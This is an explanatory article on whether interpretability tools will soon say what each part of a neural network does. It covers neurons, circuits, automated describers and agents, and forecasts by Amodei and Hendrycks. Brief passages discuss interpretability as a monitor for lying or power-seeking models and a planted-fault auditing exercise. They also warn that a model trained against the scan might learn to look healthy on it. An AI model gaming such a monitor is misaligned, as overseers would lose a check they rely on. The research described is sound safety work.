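# Will tools soon be able to say what each part of a neural network does?

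## What would it mean to know what each part of a neural network does?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its output. A neural network is a very long calculation, made mostly of multiplications and additions, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data, but they do not write the procedures that the finished network follows, and they almost never know what those procedures are. Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. In this comparison, the weights are like the program's binary file, the numbers that the network computes on a particular input are like the program's memory while it runs, and a neuron is like a variable in that memory.

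*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, is the field's fullest statement of its aims. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Its list of goals includes monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing a system's internals, predicting how it will act in situations nobody has tried, and extracting knowledge that the network has and people lack. A tool that helps an engineer adjust a model would meet the second half of the definition while falling far short of the first, so two people who speak of "understanding" a network can mean very different levels of achievement.

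Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers first decompose the network into parts, then describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the descriptions. If a description fails its test, either it was wrong or the network was divided in the wrong places. In a second approach, researchers start with a concept they already have, such as deception, and search the network for parts that correspond to it. A tool that says what *each* part does belongs to the first approach, because it has to cover every part, including those that match no concept anyone thought to look for. A network may well contain such parts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It had learned to use Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, instead of carrying as a person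 would, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks, and each block adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

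r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector at one token position after block i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the block's attention heads contribute, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what its MLP layer contributes (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network). The running vector is called the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, so a part in block 3 can affect a part in block 30 without going through the blocks between them.

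Attention heads move information between token positions. For example, a model that has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" or "do" must match the verb to "athlete", which is singular, and not to the nearer word "managers". The model makes its prediction at the position of "like", and only attention heads can bring information about "athlete" forward to that position. The MLP layer processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and each neuron computes a single number for each token, called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every token, so an account of what a neuron does has to cover what number it produces on any input and what that number causes.

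The number of neurons varies a great deal between models. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. Newer open models are often mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP layer into many small blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. One example is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses to argue that neurons are readable. It has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, according to its developer, Alibaba Cloud. The specifications in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the model, give 40 layers, 256 experts per layer and 512 neurons per expert. Multiplying these gives 5.24 million neurons. For each token, a layer uses eight of those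 experts, with 4,096 neurons in total, plus one further expert that every token passes through.

Much larger open models exist. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers. Of those layers, 92 have 896 experts each, with 3,072 neurons per expert.

| Model | Layers | MLP neurons | Neurons in use for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 458,752 | 458,752 |
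| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 5.24 million | 163,840 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 253 million | 4.5 million |

The figures for the last two models leave out the always-on experts and Kimi K3's single ordinary MLP layer, but including them would change the figures only slightly. There are far fewer attention heads. The Qwen model has 1,120, with 16 ordinary heads in each of ten layers and 32 heads of a variant that needs less computation in each of the other thirty.

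### One neuron, worked through

Most recent models use neurons of a type called SwiGLU, or a close relative of it. The older type of neuron made one measurement of the residual stream and passed on the result if it was positive. A SwiGLU neuron makes two measurements and multiplies them. It has three weight vectors: a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector. The gate value is the dot product of the gate vector with the incoming residual stream, a number that is large when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposed directions. The up value is the same measurement made with the up vector. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out, the neuron then adds this to the residual stream:

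SiLU(gate value) × up value × output vector, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU (also called Swish, the name Gerstner and Schütze use) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero. If the gate value is 3 and the up value is −2, SiLU(3) is 3/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 3/1.05 ≈ 2.86, and the activation is 2.86 × (−2), or about −5.7. If the output vector starts with the numbers 0.1, 0 and −0.2, the neuron adds −0.57, 0 and 1.14 to the first three entries of the residual stream. Changing the up value to +2 while keeping the gate value at 3 flips the activation to +5.7, so the neuron adds 0.57, 0 and −1.14 instead.

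So a strongly negative activation has a large effect in the opposite direction from a positive one, and it occurs on different inputs, those on the other side of the up vector. Researchers therefore often treat the two signs of a neuron's activation, its two poles, as separate things to explain. Choi and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for the positive and negative poles of every neuron in their Llama model. One neuron is most negative on text about Portland, Puget Sound and houses for sale in Kent, Washington, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". These poles are related as west and east, but the eastern Sierra is in California, which suggests that the positive pole tracks the word more than the region. The formula doesn't require a neuron's two poles to be related at all.

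A positive activation doesn't show whether the gate and up values were both positive or both negative. With a gate value of −3 and an up value of −2, for example, SiLU(−3) is about −0.14 and the activation is +0.28. (SiLU never drops below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate value can have a sizeable activation only if its up value is very far from zero.) Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the token "again". In 67.7% of its activations, the gate value is positive and the up value is negative, and the next word is usually some other adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". This is surprising because its gate and up vectors both point away from "again" and resemble each other, which should make the two values usually agree in sign and the activation mostly positive. Both values are negative 17.3% of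 the time, and the largest activations of that kind come where "again" is the right next token or a plausible one, for instance after "once". Gerstner and Schütze saw no pattern when both values were positive. A tool that collected only the neuron's largest positive activations would have returned these patternless examples and missed the ones that can be interpreted.

Neurons also contain most of the model's weights. Each neuron in the Qwen model has three vectors of 2,048 weights, or 6,144 in total, so its 5.24 million neurons contain about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion weights. An account that explained the attention heads perfectly but left out the neurons would omit nine-tenths of the weights learned in training.

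### Features, circuits and ablation

A neuron is a part that the network's designers put there, but it may not be a natural unit of meaning. Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that the network is thought to represent. They usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. If a model has a characteristic pattern of activations whenever the text is in Korean, then "this is Korean" is a feature, whether or not any single neuron tracks it. Although the term is widely used, Sharkey and colleagues count its lack of a satisfactory formal definition among the field's most significant open questions.

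A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Because of examples like these, much of the field spent several years training artificial parts to study in place of neurons.

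A *circuit* is a set of parts and the connections among them that together carry out a piece of computation. Arora and colleagues traced one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Their method picked out 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. The researchers chose by hand 23 of these whose descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including a "Texas" group, a "say a capital" group and a "say Austin" group. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

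*Ablation* means switching a part off, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. But zero can be an unusual value for a neuron and can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often use mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation over many texts. A less drastic method is to scale the activation up or down. Arora and colleagues did this with the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group, varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value over 50 questions like the one about Dallas. For most of the questions, adjusting this one neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

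### Five levels of knowing what a part does

People who say they know what a neuron does may mean any of several things. Five of these follow, from least to most ambitious.

1. Naming: someone can state in a phrase what kind of text makes the part fire.
2. Predicting firing: given new text and nothing but the description, someone can say where the part will fire and how strongly.
3. Predicting removal: someone can say in advance how the model's output will change if the part is ablated.
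4. Explaining a role: for one behaviour, someone can say which parts drive this one, which parts use its output, and how the whole set produces the behaviour.
5. Accounting for the whole: the descriptions of all the parts and their connections, taken together, predict what the model will do on inputs of any kind.

It is easy to name a neuron after what its most activating texts share, because almost any collection of texts has something in common, but the name may not predict when the neuron activates. Choi and colleagues' system proposed five descriptions for the positive pole of one neuron in Llama's last layer. The researchers had a second model use each description to predict the neuron's activations on fresh text, then computed the correlation between predicted and real values, where 1 would be perfect. The description "mentions of stability, reliability" scored only 0.08, though it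 might well have satisfied a reader who saw "stable" among the neuron's most activating texts. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86, because the neuron was responding to spelling.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field as requiring falsifiable explanations, meaning ones that could turn out to be wrong. A description meets this condition if it gives numerical predictions of a neuron's activations on unseen text, but a bare name hardly does, since a sufficiently vague phrase fits any text. The result of such a test also depends on which text is used. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 held-out passages where the neuron fired most strongly plus 5 random ones, which reveals little about the middling activations that make up much of a neuron's activity.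 They report that the behaviours they want to explain sometimes depend on activations in that lower range.

Predicting when a neuron fires is different from predicting what it does, because the gate and up vectors determine when it fires, the output vector determines what it adds, and training can set these independently. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons by how the two sides relate. An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, a depletion neuron removes the direction it detects, and other neurons write something unrelated to what they detect. Two neurons could therefore fire on identical text and have opposite effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John"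 both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its effect is simple to describe. The automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, so it wouldn't have helped someone predict the effect of removing the neuron.

A test can also combine the two levels. Tigges and colleagues have a model simulate a neuron's activations from its description, then measure how much of the damage from ablating the neuron is repaired by the simulated values. An error in the simulation therefore affects the result only to the extent that it affects the network's predictions. The levels do not strictly build on one another, though. A researcher can ablate a neuron and record the damage without knowing what makes it fire. This measures the neuron's importance, but it becomes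 knowledge at the third level only when someone can predict the result for a case not yet tried.

Explaining a part's role requires identifying a circuit, and the circuit must then be tested. The usual test is faithfulness, which compares the circuit working alone with the full model. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and ablating every part under study reduces that gap to 0. If the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, still produces a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The reverse test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. If the gap then falls to near 0, no other part was doing the same job, and the circuit is complete. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B.

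That result is strong, but the task is narrow. Both measures test whether the set contains the right neurons, not whether a researcher's explanation of those neurons is correct. In the Dallas example, the explanation rests on 23 of the 257 neurons that the tracing method found, and people selected those 23 because their descriptions made sense. One of the six groups, the neurons for the general idea of a state, fitted the explanation well, yet the model's top answer stayed the same when the researchers turned that group up or down. Knowing a neuron's role in one behaviour also doesn't tell us what it does in others, so Tigges and colleagues trace the circuits that a neuron takes part in across many contexts to find out how many distinct jobs it has.

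The highest level is prediction on arbitrary inputs, the first half of the field's own definition. Bricken and colleagues set a similar standard for a single layer, requiring that a good set of features explain a significant portion of what the layer does. They propose measuring this with the loss, the standard measure of how wrong a model's next-token predictions are. If researchers replace a layer with their account of it and the loss rises sharply, the account left out something the model was using.

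A complete catalogue of neurons would not by itself reach this level. For the Qwen model, it would have about 10.5 million entries, one for each pole, which automated tools could manage. But every layer reads the same residual stream, so any neuron can in principle influence any neuron in a later layer. With 131,072 neurons in each of 40 layers, that makes about 13 trillion possible direct connections between pairs of neurons, not counting influence that passes through attention from one token position to another. Even the neurons in use for a single token have about 13 billion possible connections between them. Most of these connections may be too weak to matter, but researchers would have to measure them to find out, because a list of what fires each neuron does not show how strongly it affects others.

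## Who predicts that such tools are near, and what exactly do they predict?

The best-known dated prediction comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that if the field stays on its current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (April 2030 to April 2035). He called such a tool a true "MRI for AI". He gave no probability, so "strongly" could mean 75% or 95%.

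Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least two years before the forecast window opens. Because this is a goal and not a forecast, Anthropic could miss it without making his longer-term forecast wrong. Either Amodei had an easier achievement in mind for 2027, or he set his researchers a target earlier than the date he would bet on.

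The goal would be hard to score. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year, and checking for "most model problems" would require counting all of a model's problems, which nobody can do. Researchers can plant problems on purpose and see how many an investigating team finds, but a good result doesn't show how many natural problems the same methods would miss. The forecast is somewhat more specific, because Amodei lists what the scan should have a high probability of finding: tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses.

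### A check-up is not a parts list

Amodei uses the image of an MRI for two different ambitions. Early in the essay, he describes a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is close to the fifth level of understanding, accounting for the whole. His later bet is only about diagnosing problems. A tool might catch a model lying without describing most of its neurons, just as a hospital MRI can reveal a tumour although no one knows what each cell in the patient's body is doing. Amodei didn't predict when tools will be able to identify what every part of a model does, though a reader who remembers the first image could easily think he did.

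Amodei argues that even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, someone would still have to turn that knowledge into a way of finding faults. Continuing his comparison with medical scans, he says developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan shows, because the model might learn to look healthy on it. The scan would then no longer be an independent check.

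### Amodei's reasons and caveats

Amodei's confidence came from a series of recent results. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. To address this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. Many of these features were easier to understand than the neurons. One, for example, represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, the method found more than 30 million features, and an AI system helped to describe them. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected the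 model's output.

The researchers then began tracing circuits, including one for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and one for planning rhymes ahead in a poem. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show that they needed the tools. Amodei's case rests mainly on the speed of progress. He wrote that a year earlier, Anthropic could neither trace a model's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it.

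Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. The billion is a guess, since researchers can't count concepts they haven't found. Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Nine months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he put the number of identifiable features at "tens of millions", the same order of magnitude.

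His other worry was that AI might advance too fast. He thought that systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before his forecast window opens. A working scan in 2032 would prove his forecast right but could arrive too late for the models he most wanted to examine. This is one of his arguments for restricting chip exports to China, because a lead of a year or two could decide whether the scan works by the time it is needed.

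### What became of the 2027 goal

Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. On 19 October 2026 it contained five dated goals, on security, investigations of misuse, monitoring of the company's own AI development, and two policy proposals. The 2027 interpretability goal was not among them, and the roadmap does not record it as met or withdrawn. Anthropic may still hold the goal, because the roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities and the public version has redactions.

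The roadmap once included a weaker interpretability target. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and retired goals, the company set a goal in February 2026 called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after its document on how Claude should behave. Part of the goal, due on 1 October, was to use interpretability so that it gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" when the company assessed its models. Assessors should learn something from looking inside a model that they couldn't learn from watching what it does. A method that caught one extra fault in fifty might meet that standard while falling far short of detecting most problems. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal, compared with high confidence in the rest of the assessment work, and warned that applying these techniques to a new model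 might take longer than the time before release.

Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from it. Anthropic did not say then whether this evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed.

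The company's later statements don't repeat the date. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei still presents interpretability as a way to diagnose models and says that Anthropic now uses it in audits before release, but he sets no deadline in that passage. He does set a goal for 2026, which is to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to safety work likely to have an impact within 18 months.

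The newest optimism comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata offers as a working hypothesis that most neurons are already legible and that the outlook for the field "may be far better" than he had feared. His central claim is about how hard the problem is and has no date attached, so it could be true even if the work takes another fifteen years.

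### The case that it will not work

A month after Amodei's first essay, AI Frontiers published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), which argued that the field should scale back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The article's forecast is that, for the purposes of strategy, people should assume mechanistic interpretability will not work out. The forecast has no probability or date, so no one could ever confirm it.

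Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that large neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists and most psychologists study higher-level patterns, with properties that no single part has, rather than following each molecule of air or each neuron. As evidence that neural networks are similar, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when entire layers are missing. If a model can do without a whole layer, a description of one neuron in that layer seems unlikely to explain much.

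The comparison with weather is limited, though, because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, whereas training gives every neuron its own weights. A model can also withstand damage on average and still depend on a few parts for a given answer. For example, one "say a capital" neuron mattered a great deal for questions like the one about Dallas.

A second argument, from Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that a short explanation probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

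This is a strong objection to a short explanation of a whole model, but a parts list needn't be short. If a tool wrote 20 words for each of the Qwen model's 10.5 million neuron poles, the list would run to 210 million words. That is about 1.3 gigabytes of text, compared with about 70 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes each. A person would need about seven years to read it full-time, but software could search it in moments. Individual descriptions can also be brief because they rely on what the reader already knows. "Fires on text about Portland" doesn't explain what Portland is, so it could be accurate without helping anyone build a smaller model.

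The objection about rare cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that any summary will leave these out. A twenty-word description of a neuron will probably cover what it usually does, but the unusual cases often matter most for safety. If a model behaves well except under one rare condition, a tool that describes only its normal behaviour will give a falsely reassuring report.

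Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.
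- A neuron in the language model BERT. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated it most, but a different pattern when they used another dataset.
- A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind. Researchers spent months finding a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
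- Sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. DeepMind's researchers made them a lower priority in March 2025.

Some of these failures count more than others against a tool that describes parts. Saliency maps explain a decision by highlighting regions of the input, so their failure is weak evidence about whether neurons have describable jobs. The BERT result is more relevant because it shows that a description based on one set of texts can fail on another. The Chinchilla study took months of labour and explained only part of what the model was doing. AI agents might remove the labour, but faster work wouldn't make the explanation complete. The verdict on returns dates from May 2025, before Anthropic reported using interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards.

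Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. This method starts from a property such as honesty, finds the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it, and strengthens or weakens that pattern. They agree that an "MRI for AI" would be useful, and point out that a real MRI shows which regions of a brain are active, not a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. So they disagree with Amodei more about how to build a diagnostic tool than about whether to build one. A tool built with their method could prove both Amodei's prediction and their view of mechanistic interpretability right.

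In his January 2026 passage on interpretability, Amodei repeats the case for looking inside models but does not address these arguments. Other researchers contradict some of the article's premises, though they were not replying to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say people merely assume that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a person could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, adopt the hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that neurons are often polysemantic, but Cammarata disputes this for modern language models.

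### Three claims inside the prediction

The prediction that tools will soon say what each part does, and how the parts work together, combines three claims that could fail separately.

One claim is that nearly every part has a description short enough to read and accurate enough to predict what the part will do. Tigges and colleagues make this claim when they call neurons "concisely describable" and "predictable". The claim is about the network, regardless of who or what describes it. If a typical neuron had fifty unrelated jobs, even a perfect tool could only return a list of fifty items.

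Another is that describing the parts can be automated at scale. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each neuron pole would need about 875 working years for the Qwen model and some 42,000 for Kimi K3. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing the work. Automated systems can handle very large numbers of parts, as with the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But the descriptions also have to be right, and people can check only a tiny sample by hand. Even if every neuron has a good short description, the tool could fail to find it.

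The last claim is that the descriptions together explain the network's mechanisms. Even a complete and correct catalogue of neurons would not guarantee this. An engineer could list what turns on every transistor in a chip and still not know whether the chip was sorting names or playing chess. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about emergence applies mainly to this claim, because the argument would hold even if every neuron had one clear job.

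## How does an automated tool describe one component, and can it do so for millions?

In automated interpretability, one AI model describes the parts of another and software scores the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the procedure that most such tools still build on. It involves a subject model, which contains the neuron, a describer, which writes the description, and a simulator, which uses the description to predict when the neuron will fire. For one neuron, the steps are:

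1. Collect. The subject model processes a large body of text while software records the neuron's activation on every token. The excerpts with the highest activations become the evidence.
2. Describe. The describer reads some of these excerpts, with the activations marked, and writes a phrase about what they have in common.
3. Predict. The simulator receives the phrase and some fresh text, but not the real activations, and predicts a value for each token, usually from 0 to 10.
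4. Score. Software computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Choi and colleagues drew their excerpts from a large set of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and showed the describer 10 to 20 excerpts at a time. Scores were higher when they put brackets around the strongly activating tokens than when they printed a number after every token. Asking the describer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because its guesses became less varied.

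### Scoring five tokens

Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines, and the fresh text is "Reports are due this Friday". A simulator makes one set of predictions from the description "words about deadlines" and another from "days of the week".

| | Reports | are | due | this | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Predicted from "words about deadlines" | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
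| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation depends on how far each number lies from the average of its own row. With x for the real activations, y for the predictions and a bar for an average, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The real activations average 4, so their differences from the average are −4, −3, 5, −1 and 3. The "deadlines" predictions average 3, with differences of −2, −3, 5, −1 and 1. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives 8 + 9 + 25 + 1 + 3 = 46. The squared differences add up to 60 for the real values and 40 for the predictions, so r = 46/√(60 × 40), or about 0.94. The same calculation for "days of the week" gives 30/√4800, or about 0.43. That description correctly predicts the neuron's activity on "Friday" but misses it on "due", where the neuron is most active.

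Halving every prediction would leave the score at 0.94, because the formula divides by the size of the differences. A high score therefore means the simulator predicted the pattern of activity, but its predictions of the strength could still be badly wrong.

Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" would predict firing on every "stop", but it could still reach a high correlation if the test passages are mainly ones where the feature fires strongly. Almost every "stop" in those passages follows "don't" or "won't", so few of the predictions would be wrong. EleutherAI therefore measures precision (how many of the predicted firings are real) separately from recall (how many of the real firings the description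 predicts).

### From GPT-4 to trained describers

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 as both describer and simulator and applied the procedure to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. The average score was about 0.15. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, got a description that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting" in its summary of the project. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported high error rates in even the most confident of GPT-4's descriptions, and little or no sign that the neurons had a causal effect on the concepts named.

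Such low scores could mean that GPT-4 was a poor describer or that the neurons had no short description to find. OpenAI acknowledged both possibilities, and the experiment could not separate them. (Cammarata, who now argues that most neurons are legible, had the original idea of asking GPT-4 to explain them.)

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, improved the tool by training its models specifically for this task. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 Llama neurons, at both poles. The researchers used a small Llama model, which they had trained as a simulator, to pick the best candidate from each set, and trained GPT-4o-mini further on the chosen descriptions. The trained describer then wrote 25 candidates for each pole of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers published the best of each 25.

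On 100 randomly chosen neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Descriptions by a human expert, who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could test wordings on the simulator, scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have favored the automated ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained simulator. The automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. Because the descriptions were the same in both tests, the whole drop from 0.61 to 0.38 came from changing the simulator. Scores from different projects are therefore hard to compare, since they depend on the simulator as well as the description. The rise from 0.15 to 0.61 in eighteen months is due partly to better descriptions, partly to a better simulator and partly to a change of subject model.

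Newer describers no longer have to fit each part into one phrase. In *RouterInterp* (2026), which describes whole experts in mixture-of-experts models, the describer writes a separate description for each distinct pattern in the evidence. The prompt also requires context, such as "an opening bracket straight after a function name in Python code" rather than just "an opening bracket". For neurons, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire now have AI agents write the descriptions.

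A different approach interprets a model's weights without using activations. Willison's post *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (November 2026) describes research in which GPT-6 Astra interpreted and modified the weights of a model that the researchers had written out as plain text. Only a tiny model fits into a prompt in that form, so the method cannot yet be used on a network with billions of weights.

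### Agents that run experiments

A describer that only reads excerpts cannot check its guess. If every excerpt with a high activation contains both a dog and a leash, it cannot tell which of them the neuron responds to. An interpretability agent is an AI model with tools for running experiments, so it can make a picture of a dog without a leash and measure whether the neuron still activates.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an influential early agent for studying models that process images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as input, to write short Python programs that call its tools. It often begins by fetching the 15 images that activate a neuron most. If they suggest that the neuron responds to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, or edit a photograph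 to replace the tie with a plain shirt. It measures the neuron's activation on each new image, revises its hypothesis and tests again.

To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons, image detectors that each follow a chosen rule. Some detect a single thing, others either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and others one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the true rule. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons, and to those of MILAN, an older system that labels a fixed set of images, in 73%. Earlier agents did worse on a related benchmark of functions with known behaviour, failing to describe almost half of them accurately, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*.

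MAIA's result on synthetic neurons shows that an agent can find a short description of a neuron when one exists. But every synthetic neuron was built to have one, so the test doesn't measure how many real neurons do.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) brought the method to language models, applying it to learned features instead of neurons. One copy of GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a feature, another writes a text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, and others use the measured activation to accept, reject or refine the explanation. For example, the public database Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". When the system tested this description, the feature did not fire on "won't" or "don't" but did respond to "can't".

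Han and colleagues compared the two sources on 120 features from three models. Texts that another model wrote from SAGE's descriptions activated the feature far more reliably than texts written from the other source's. In the deepest layer tested in one model, the success rate was 0.67 for SAGE and 0.12 for the other source. SAGE's improvement at predicting activations on existing text ranged from nothing to 0.18. The larger gain on new texts fits the agent's method, since it mostly writes texts to make a feature fire and gets most of its feedback on whether they do.

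*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) added a more careful control. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It starts from a one-shot description and revises it up to four times. One feature was first described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" but turned out to respond to informal French. For another, explanations about computer code and about medical research scored about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature had several meanings.

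A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o-mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weak evidence that revising usually helps, because each comparison included one first draft and up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. The agent clearly improves some bad descriptions, as in the French example.

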